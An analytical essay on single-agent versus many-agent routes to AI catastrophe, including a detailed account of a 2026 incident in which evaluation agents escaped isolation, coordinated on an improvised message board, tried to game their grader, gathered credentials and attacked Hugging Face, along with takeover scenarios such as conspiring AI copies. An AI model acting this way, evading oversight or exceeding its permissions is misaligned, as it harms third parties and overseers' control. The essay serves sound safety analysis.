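# Single-agent and many-agent routes to an AI catastrophe

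## What the question asks

Researchers who think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe disagree about how it would happen, and most of the disagreement concerns two claims. The first is that one AI agent could become so much better than people at science, planning and persuasion that it would find a way to take control of the world and carry it out before anyone could stop it. The second is that companies, governments and individuals could keep handing work and decisions to many AI systems, because each handover benefits them, until the economy and the state run without people and people can no longer change course. This could happen even if no AI system outthinks humanity or means it any harm.

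A global catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its future. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets a lower bar and counts several million deaths as catastrophic. A pandemic of that size would not qualify here if the survivors could still rebuild and choose their future. Our definition is closer to what philosophers call an existential catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes to be extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Anyone who claims that AI could cause such a catastrophe without extinction has to explain both how people would lose control and why they would never regain it, and the second part usually receives much less attention.

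### The terms

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. One example is a program that, when told to repair a software fault, reads the files, runs tests and tries again if they fail. A chatbot that answers one question is barely an agent.

People are disempowered when they lose the ability to influence the systems their lives depend on. A takeover is disempowerment that AI systems bring about on purpose, by force, deception or both. People can also be disempowered without a takeover. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) gives two examples. A group of humans could use AI to seize power for itself, or AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it and can no longer shape what happens.

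Bales also distinguishes three ways a takeover might disempower people. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over what people do (domination). They might leave people unable to secure food, shelter and a decent life (incapacitation). Or humanity as a species might lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). Only disenfranchisement matches the definition of catastrophe above, and it can happen without the other two. People could live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they had no say in. A human dictator who ruled through AI would dominate nearly everybody without disenfranchising the species, because a human would still be making the decisions. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to gain extremely large amounts of power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

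A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or resources large enough to dominate all rivals. An agent that used one would bring about a unipolar outcome, in which one agent controls the future. Many writers call such an agent a singleton. In a multipolar outcome, several agents hold comparable power. Both terms describe where events end up, which can differ from where they start. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, describes humanity's present situation as multipolar and potentially unstable. It argues that a multipolar situation can turn into a singleton but not the reverse, because a singleton would have the motive and the means to suppress any new rival. The essay offers little support for this claim about suppressing rivals, but if it is right, a contest among many agents could still end with one in control.

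### How the two pictures formed

Kasirzadeh traces the general worry about an AI catastrophe from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines.

The split between the two pictures dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which, as Scott Alexander puts it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, various people improve various technologies over decades and each improvement gives others something to build on. Yudkowsky expected one system to race ahead.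 The debate was officially about speed, but it also covered the number of agents, and Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote posts under titles such as "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK". Since then, people have tended to associate fast progress with a single agent and slow progress with many.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the single-agent claim its standard form and much of its vocabulary, including the phrase "decisive strategic advantage". Kasirzadeh sets out the two theses on which arguments of this type usually rest. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any level of intelligence could have any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Together, the theses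 imply that a harmless-sounding goal does not make a system safe. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off and to use the atoms in their bodies as raw material.

In a 2019 report on comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a single agent. He thought very capable AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Such services could still speed up AI research. Bales cites Drexler for a feedback loop in which AI tools help people build better AI tools, and no one system has to redesign itself. On 17 March 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like*. He rejected the stock image of one malicious AI that surprises its makers and instead described two other kinds of failure, a slow "whimper" and a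 sudden "bang".

Two papers published in 2025 gave fuller theories of gradual catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025; conference version later at the International Conference on Machine Learning) argued that incremental AI progress could remove human influence from the economy, culture and the state without a takeover. Kasirzadeh, in a *Philosophical Studies* paper that had earlier circulated as a preprint, contrasted a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse.

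*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) continues the debate with a critique of these two papers. It points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power step by step. The single-agent claim also requires a lot of progress, but the assumption that progress will be uninterrupted is harder to defend on a slow path because people have time to intervene.

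### Number, speed and intent

The choice between a single-agent and a many-agent route mixes three questions that need separate answers: how many agents take part, whether people lose control suddenly or over years, and whether any AI intends the result.

Chin treats "intent" and "polarity" (one agent or several) as distinct dimensions of a risk, but rates sudden loss of control as single-agent, and gradual loss as multi-agent and unintentional. These ratings fairly describe the scenarios that people usually discuss. They don't rule out other combinations, and Chin's historical analogies suggest that others are possible.

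The analogy for sudden loss is the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende. The coup was quick and deliberate, but it was carried out by a large organisation of people acting together. For gradual loss, Chin picks the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when leading US share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. One very large sell order set it off, and high-frequency trading algorithms then sold in response. The fall took minutes, although the market had taken years to move to automated trading. "Gradual" can therefore describe the build-up, the loss itself, or both, and writers should specify which they mean.

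Sorted by number and by the speed of the loss itself, the best-known scenarios fill all four places:

| | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | Yudkowsky's "foom": an AI improves itself so fast that nobody can respond | The smooth route in *Paths to singleton*: one AI compounds small gains until it controls everything |
| **Many agents** | Christiano's "bang": systems that seek influence spread, then control breaks down abruptly | The gradual disempowerment of Kulveit and colleagues: AI replaces people in one role after another |

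The slow rise of a single agent gets little discussion. *Paths to singleton* lists several ways an AI project could make steady gains: it could improve its own algorithms, trade for computing hardware, seize other people's hardware, or attract the best researchers through its prestige. If the project kept its advances to itself and used the gains to make more, it might eventually build a lead that rivals could not close, even if no single week looked like a takeover. If it sold its advances, or if they leaked, rivals could keep up and the outcome would more likely stay multipolar.

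Many agents can also act suddenly. They might coordinate, or they might fail in the same way at the same time without coordinating, because of a shared cause such as a flaw in the model they all run on. Engineers call this second case correlated failure. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table, because the weakening takes years but the final collapse can happen quickly.

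Intent is a further question in all four cases. Chin marks it as "variable" for sudden loss because a single AI need only be competent enough to make and execute plans that end in catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment requires no AI to want power. This affects what counts as evidence. Experiments that look for deception and hidden aims bear directly on the danger if it comes from an AI's hidden aims, but if it comes from AI replacing people, they could all find neither while the problem grew.

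### What "loss of control" covers

Official documents tend to discuss these scenarios under the heading "loss of control", which is less precise than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science that Yoshua Bengio chairs, applies the phrase to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The number of systems is thus left open. The review names three conditions for such a scenario:

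- AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities in harmful ways.
- People deploy them where they have the access and the opportunity to do harm.

A footnote then narrows the subject to active loss of control. The chapter leaves out the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so broadly that they undermine their own control. A separate chapter on human autonomy covers part of that topic.

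*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from August, uses a different definition, which covers passive ceding of control as well as active subversion. Its scenarios range from one system to many and from accidental to intentional. It includes AI systems slowly accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence. It also includes people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, a possibility that neither of the two main claims features.

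"Loss of control" therefore means roughly "takeover" in the first document and "takeover or gradual disempowerment" in the second, so a probability of it is hard to interpret until its author says which is meant. Judgements about present systems have the same problem. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. The *Singapore Consensus* repeated this finding in August but cited the earlier review for it, so it is not independent evidence. The finding concerns the ability to evade oversight, execute long plans and defeat countermeasures. Passive loss of control requires none of these abilities, only systems useful enough for people to rely on.

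### The premises

The single-agent claim is a chain, and doubt about any link weakens the whole. Apart from the links below, it needs an agent whose goals leave no room for human interests. Bales reports the usual reason for expecting one: ensuring that an AI system has desirable goals means solving technical problems that nobody has yet solved. There are replies. Training might instil firm restrictions on the means that a system will use, for instance, or developers might decline to deploy a system that disregards people. Granting such an agent, the claim requires that:

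1. One system, or a great many running copies of one model (instances), can behave as a single agent. *Paths to singleton* simply assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough for this.
2. The agent can infer most of what it needs from data that already exist, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 story "That Alien Message". The inference gap, a working term and not a standard one, is the distance between what those data settle and what the agent must know in order to succeed.
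3. It can close the rest of the gap through experiment and practice, quickly enough and without provoking a response that stops it.
4. It can turn ability into control over money, machines and people, as the fictional AI Sable does in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.
5. Its lead time, meaning how far in time it is ahead of the next most capable system, lasts long enough to become a decisive strategic advantage. Much depends here on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next.

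The many-agent claim requires less of any one system and more of society. It also comes in two versions that can fail separately. The sudden version depends on premise 6, and the gradual version can do without it but needs all of the others:

6. Many agents can cause a catastrophe together, either by coordinating or through correlated failure.
7. AI replaces human labour so widely that the economy no longer depends on people, who lose their income and bargaining power as a result.
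8. Governments and cultural institutions also stop depending on people, so that votes and protests lose their force, and each loss of influence makes the next one easier.
9. People who see this happening cannot reverse it, whether because they have too little power left or because they cannot act together in time.

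## What counts as a single agent

The first premise requires that many instances of one model can behave as a single agent. Whether they can depends on what "single" means, and the word is ambiguous when applied to AI. Someone who warns that "an AI" will seize power may be picturing one process on one computer or ten million of them. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run thousands of instances at once. Every instance starts from the same weights, but each has access only to its own context, which consists of the instructions it received, the files it opened and the text it has written so far. Two instances can therefore have the same dispositions but no information about each other. This has never been true of two people, so everyday intuitions about one mind and many minds don't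 help much.

### Four tests

There are at least four ways to decide whether several AI instances count as one agent. Under the weights test, they do if they run on the same weights. Under the communication test, they do if they share a memory, or exchange messages so freely that the rest can use whatever one of them learns. The goal test requires that they try to bring about the same outcome. The control test requires that a single person, program or instance can direct or stop them all.

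The tests agree about a single chatbot session and about almost nothing else:

| | Same weights | Shared memory or communication | Shared goal | One point of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chatbot session** | One agent | One | One, so far as it has a goal | One: the user or provider can end it |
| **A million instances of one model** | One | A million, unless something connects them | Depends on what the goal refers to | One, if a single developer runs them all |
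| **Different models under one orchestrating program** | Several | One | One, if the program sets it | One: the program |
| **A company** | Many: no two employees are alike | Roughly one | Partly | One on paper |

The million instances are the most important case for the single-agent claim. Their identical weights don't guarantee a common goal, even when they guarantee that every instance's goal is worded the same way. Suppose training leaves every instance with the goal "get a passing grade on the task assigned to me". "Me" refers to a different instance each time, so if only one can pass, the copies are rivals. If the goal is instead "make as many paperclips as possible", all million have the same aim, and any of them would accept being switched off if that led to more paperclips.

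A group of different models directed by one program fails only the weights test. For example, the program might send coding to one model and web searches to another, then have a third check the results. If this system took over a government, it would be odd to say that several agents had done it.

Companies are a problem for the control test because a group can act as a single agent without anyone in command. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, point out that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency that no individual member can fully control. We say that a company bought a rival or broke the law, and courts agree, although no one person inside could have made it do either.

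### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents proved harder to classify by these tests than any invented case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for others, and within hours they had improvised a message board.

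OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them, without instructions from any human, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers got into parts of its production systems.

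If we count agents by their weights, two attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the instances ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. But this method also groups the attackers with instances of both models that never found the board, and with every copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that a customer was using to write emails. It even groups them with the instances that helped investigate the attack, because METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considered whether the model might have lied in its analysis, and noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Shared weights are a good reason to suspect that instances will behave alike or favour one another, but they are a poor way to count the agents responsible for an action.

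The communication test gives a more sensible group, the roughly 1,200 agents on the board. They shared findings and tools, and an agent whose run was ending could pass on its notes. The board's founder did this when a newcomer appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer chose a name to distinguish itself from its predecessor, so the agents themselves were counting by instance. But communication was patchy. Agents mistook one another's identities, and some eventually used cryptographic signatures to prove who had sent a message.

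#### What the agents wanted

The goal test is harder to apply because it depends on motive. Many agents had already obtained the answers to their tasks illegitimately. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the grader worked, rather than stealing answer keys. When its analysis agents classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. The analysis agents judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

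OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The two accounts overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt might reveal both a solution and how the grader works. But the difference matters for counting agents, because the solution to one task helps only the agents assigned that task, while a way past the grader would help all of them. On METR's reading, then, the agents had separate goals but a common means of reaching them.

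Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help others. This looks like devotion to a collective goal, and several agents described it that way. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented one type of experiment called off its own attempt minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. Purely selfish agents, however, would be expected to free-ride on the work of others, and METR saw no sign of agents trying to do this.

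#### Who was in charge

No agent in the group ran all of it. The most prominent early organiser sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. But it played a minor part in the attack itself, and METR identified eleven other agents as leading coordinators of the attack.

The agents also developed conventions for calling a halt or vetoing a plan, which sometimes worked. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI's description of the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence" seems fair.

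From outside there was a single point of control, because OpenAI could stop every run. It began to do so on 19 July, when a security alert led it to later activity on its own systems. Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. A point of control is not much use if nobody knows to use it, so the test should also require that someone is able to notice the problem.

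The group most resembles the company among the four cases in the table, but it assembled itself in about three days and nearly all its members were copies of each other. Being copies seems to have helped them act together. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, although no one had ordered them all to. METR also saw agents understand messages that seemed far too terse to make sense, and suggested that instances of the same or similar models share context without having to state it.

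The copies may have cooperated because of how they were trained, so their behaviour doesn't show that copies naturally cooperate. OpenAI says in its technical report that it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and it thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out of that training. A model trained to compete with its copies might have behaved differently. The 90% figure also covers only agents that had already chosen to use the board. METR warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

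### Karnofsky's population argument

Most single-agent stories involve an AI far more intelligent than humans. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a large number of AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were superintelligent. In his scenario, a company builds an AI roughly as capable as a person and puts so many copies to work that people cannot oversee them all. If the copies conspired, they could gather resources at physical sites where humans could not interfere, and defeat humanity from there.

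The argument depends on there being enough copies, and Karnofsky estimated the number from the hardware used in training. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, and when training ends the machines are still there. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecasts, which compare AI systems with the computing power of the brain. Training a human-level system might take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy might take 10^14 operations per second. Then:

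10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 320 million years of work by one copy, or 320 million copies running for a year each. Karnofsky spoke of several hundred million.

This number is unreliable as a forecast, partly because both inputs are guesses and it changes in proportion to each. If training takes a hundred times less computation and running the model takes the same amount as before, the number drops to about 3 million. Such a drop is plausible. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so training the model would require either much cheaper computing or a way to train with less of it.

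The calculation gives a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. Hardware that trained the model in one year could run 320 million copies at once, while hardware that took three years could run about 107 million. Both figures apply only if the owner uses all of the hardware to run copies, and it might prefer to train the next model or, in a military race, run weapons and surveillance.

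A more basic objection is that more copies do not necessarily produce more useful work. A trading firm with a million new analysts would have to invent jobs for them, prioritize those jobs and stop people from duplicating each other's work. Research that splits into independent pieces may have less of this problem, but anything that ends in a physical product still has to wait for factories and trials. The Hugging Face incident offers a little evidence. METR thinks the group of agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found the general way past the grader that they were looking for.

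I don't think these objections defeat Karnofsky's argument, because it doesn't depend on there being 320 million copies. Three million tireless workers with a common plan would be alarming enough. The argument does depend on the common plan, though. If 300 million copies each cared only about their own assignment, they would be a labour force rather than a single agent. Whether they would ever conspire depends on the conditions for collusion, which I discuss later with the many-agent routes.

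### Is machine intelligence plural?

Evans and colleagues give a different argument against the single-agent picture. They think the idea of one enormous mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption", because intelligence has always grown by becoming more social. Among primates, it increased with group size. Language then let knowledge build up across generations, so no one had to rediscover all of it. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy created systems that outperformed the people in them. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

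Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI models. They report that in an earlier study, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did better on hard problems by simulating a debate among perspectives that question and correct one another. Nobody trained the models to do this, and rewarding a model only for correct answers strengthened the behavior. They expect agents to do something similar on a larger scale, by copying themselves, giving the copies parts of a problem and recombining the results. They conclude that policies meant to prevent a "monolithic singularity" may be aimed at a technology that will never exist, and that it would be better to build institutions in which humans and AI systems check each other.

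One reply is that copies with the same goals behave as one agent. *Paths to singleton* relies on this assumption, which greatly weakens the evidence about reasoning models. A debate inside DeepSeek-R1 happens within one set of weights and one context and ends in one answer, and R1 counts as one agent by all four tests. People also argue with themselves, and we still count each person as one agent. Likewise, an agent that splits into a thousand copies, sets them to work and merges their results is still one agent, and the copying is a good way for it to think. Whether one copy or many produced its plan makes no difference to anyone in its way.

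The historical analogy has a related weakness. Human societies count as many agents, in the sense that matters for power, because their members want different things. Each person has a body to feed and a family to favour. Copies of a model might have no such conflicts. Evans and colleagues give good reasons to expect intelligence to be *produced* socially, but we can infer little from this about whether the members of the resulting society will share the same goals.

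Still, the reply is too strong if it means that having the same goals is enough to make instances a single agent. Several of the clashes on the message board were between agents that wanted the same result but didn't know what the others were doing. Agents can also adopt goals from one another, which OpenAI lists among the causes of the incident. Some stopped working on their own tasks altogether to gather access and credentials for the group. A set of instances can therefore go from many agents to something close to one within a week.

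That should also worry anyone who hopes institutions will keep AI agents in check. The agents on the board quickly built institutions, with owners, vetoes and signatures, and mostly used them to make the attack run better. Courts and auditors restrain people because they answer to different interests. Evans and colleagues recognise this when they call for government AI systems with distinct values to check companies' AI systems. The difficulty is keeping those values distinct once the systems start talking to one another.

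### What remains to disagree about

When assessing catastrophic risk, it makes most sense to count AI instances as one agent if they pursue the same outcome and share enough information to pursue it together. Under this definition, shared weights may cause instances to act as one agent, and a point of control is a way to stop that agent.

Counting agents this way resolves some of the disagreement. Yudkowsky's racing superintelligence and Karnofsky's millions of conspiring AIs are both single agents, and people would face much the same struggle against either. The two differ in intelligence, which affects how much each could work out from existing data and how much it would have to experiment. This way of counting also mostly resolves the dispute over whether intelligence is social, since a single agent can contain a society.

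People disagree about whether copies of a model will aim for the same outcome or only have goals with the same wording. The July incident doesn't settle this because OpenAI had trained for collaboration. It is just as unclear whether systems from rival developers, with different weights and owners, would ever join forces.

The difference between takeover and gradual disempowerment also remains under any definition of a single agent. A million instances of one model might each work loyally for a different employer, with no contact between them. They count as one agent if we go by weights and as a million under the rule above, but either way, the people whose jobs they do could lose their influence.

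## How much one agent could infer from existing data

An agent that intended to take control of the world would need to know a great deal, such as how to build the machines in its plan and how people would respond to them. Some of this knowledge is already recorded, and some could be inferred from existing data, although nobody has done so yet. No agent, however intelligent, could infer the rest from existing data alone, because the data fit several answers equally well. Only this last part belongs to the inference gap.

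The gap between what an agent can infer and what it needs to know depends on its plan as well as its data. Suppose an agent has to cross a river, and its maps don't show whether the bridge is still standing. It needs that information if it plans to drive across, but not if it has a boat. Greater intelligence can therefore help an agent draw more conclusions from the same data and find plans that need fewer of them.

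### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that data imply far more than people notice. It takes place in a world like ours, except that the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The sequence looks like a binary message. It stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, or roughly half a megabyte.

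People start with the message's regularities. Each group of 32 bits differs from the next in only a few places, so the senders can't have compressed the message. After 16,384 bits it begins to approximately repeat, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high, with 32 bits in each cell. But neighbouring cells are more alike in one direction than in the other, unlike in an ordinary picture.

Years later, two theories are left. Either the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that fit only in hindsight, the researchers show gifted students the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224.

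A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits show that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, which rules out the automaton theory. The third grid, ten years later, shows how the movement is changing and forces a major revision of the physics. By the fifth, the grids look almost exactly as people expect.

Humanity turns out to be the AI. The senders are slow, not very bright beings who run our universe as a simulation, and the grids are frames of something like a video. Three of their days last half a billion human years, so humanity gets nearly two thousand years to think for every second outside. People work out the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid and persuade the senders to give them internet access. Then they trick someone into mixing vials that arrived by mail, which produces nanomachines.

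In the story, the takeover uses much more data than the decoding does. Besides seeing the seven frames, humans have exchanged messages with the senders for ages before they act, and have read some of their physics papers, from which they learn more than the senders had. One reader objected that people could decode the grids only because they had grown up in a rich world. A mind that had perceived only the grids would have had no geometry or physics to try out on them.

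Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim about our own universe. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The superintelligence might still prefer Newton's simpler theory, in which masses attract each other. The third frame matters because it shows that the apple's speed has changed, whereas two frames show only that it is moving.

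### Counting bits

A common objection is that we can learn only a finite amount about the world from a finite amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit and says that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose an agent asks a yes-or-no question, and hypotheses that hold a share *p* of the total probability imply the answer "yes". With probability *p* the answer is yes, and the agent discards the other hypotheses, which hold 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* the answer is no, and it discards *p*. The share it should expect to discard is

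*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

On average, a yes-or-no answer rules out the most probability when *p*, the probability of "yes", is one half, and then it rules out half. A lucky answer can rule out more. If only one of a thousand equally likely hypotheses implies "yes", a "yes" rules out 99.9% of the probability, but an agent should expect that answer only once in a thousand tries.

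An agent needs about 40 bits of information to single out one of a trillion equally likely hypotheses, because a trillion is about 2^40. Forty yes-or-no observations are enough if each one rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. If each observation provides only 0.01 bits, because it is noisy or mostly repeats what the agent already knew, the agent needs about 4,000. (The one-in-a-thousand question above provides about this little, 0.011 bits on average.) If the observations carry no information about which hypothesis is true, the agent can't identify it however many it collects.

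Worse reasoning also increases the amount of data an agent needs, but only by a limited factor, whereas no amount of uninformative data is enough. A comment under the story compares an agent that rules out half the hypotheses with each observation to one that rules out only a quarter. For a trillion hypotheses, the slower agent needs about 96 observations instead of 40, or 2.4 times as many, which a patient agent could manage.

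Yudkowsky's main point is that, by this count, someone could in principle learn far more from a message of four million bits than anyone in the story does. A bound can be far higher than anything people are used to, as the bound on a supernova's power is, but people who hear that something is bounded imagine a familiar bound.

His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method for learning from data. It starts with every possible computer program and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler programs count for more. It runs them all, discards any whose output contradicts the observations, and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. If a computer program could describe our universe, the true laws of physics are among the candidates from the start.

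No computer can follow this recipe, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without giving another bit of output. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish, so someone following the recipe would often not know whether to keep waiting for a program or give up on it. The people in the story have this problem on a small scale. They run their cellular automata on their largest computers, get nothing they can decode, and leave the automata running.

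Real systems can only approximate Solomonoff induction, and it is an open question how good a physically possible approximation could be. Solomonoff induction therefore sets an upper limit on what the data can reveal, but it doesn't show that any machine could get near that limit. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently.

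### What the apple leaves open

*Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal, argues that the apple claim is wrong or at least misleading. titotal grants that the first few frames reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, they could reveal that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, because points near its centre shift further than points near its edge, and patches of skin vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. The third frame reveals acceleration. But later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20. Extra detail also doesn't help if it is irrelevant. For example, a 400-megapixel camera records no more about a room than a toy camera does if both have their lens caps on.

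Yudkowsky had already allowed for both problems. He wrote that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that an agent learns nothing about a quantity from a bit uncorrelated with it. So the two of them accept the same theory of inference but disagree about how much information a video of an apple contains about the law of gravity.

titotal thinks it has very little to do with it, and gives a calculation. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. According to Newton they attract each other with a force of

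*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the gravitational force between the apples by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². With no other forces acting, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too low, apparently because the division by mass is missing, but the error doesn't affect the point. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, the apple moves about a 750,000th of a pixel. An apple falling past the camera would be in view for less than ten seconds.

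By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational force between two apples. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not remove the breeze's effect, because a second apple also changes how the air flows, which could make the pair drift together. To isolate and measure the gravitational attraction between objects, Henry Cavendish used a 160 kg ball, a balance that twists under very small forces, and a case that kept out moving air. Ordinary videos of apples would not be filmed under these conditions.

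The webcam frames show both apples speeding up equally in the same direction, with neither approaching the other. An agent that had never heard of the Earth would count this as evidence against the idea that masses attract. It could keep the idea by supposing that an object some 10^25 times heavier than an apple lies out of view, but other explanations also fit the frames and seem simpler. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might carry some hidden property like electric charge.

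titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The pictures of an apple and of grass that illustrate the essay are computer graphics, and the software behind them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An agent that confidently read general relativity off them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### Considering a theory and knowing it is true

Several readers replied that titotal had refuted a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had said only that the agent would be considering general relativity, not that it would confirm the theory. titotal had anticipated this objection and answered that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that they matter only if the agent knows enough to achieve something with them.

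The weaker claim can be made too weak to be interesting. Solomonoff induction "considers" every computable hypothesis, most of them at a minute weight, so the claim is interesting only if general relativity ranks near the top. One reader thought it might, because Einstein's equations could look about as simple as Newton's to a mind familiar with curved geometry. titotal found this hard to believe, because Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and a programmer simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, just a constant downward pull. The reader answered that a law can be simple to state even if it takes a lot of computation to apply, and that Solomonoff induction penalises only the length of the statement.

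Three frames can't settle this argument. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. With plenty of relevant data this difference stops mattering, but with hardly any it can determine how the theories rank. titotal's spaceship, however, gives Yudkowsky's position some support. Einstein arrived at general relativity partly by reflecting that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and an agent that seriously considered the spaceship would be thinking along similar lines.

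The frames still can't show which theory is true. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same position for the falling apple to within far less than a pixel, so each frame gives practically no information about which is right. Astronomers separated the theories by tracking Mercury's orbit over long periods and by photographing stars near the Sun during a solar eclipse. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree). A very capable agent could well think of general relativity after three frames, but it would have no way of knowing that the theory was right, so it couldn't count on a plan that depended on the theory.

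The more important reply is that no real AI would start with three frames, and titotal agrees. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, including general relativity and the evidence for it. The single-agent claim therefore depends on how much an AI could infer from all of recorded science that scientists have missed, and whether that would be enough for a plan to work.

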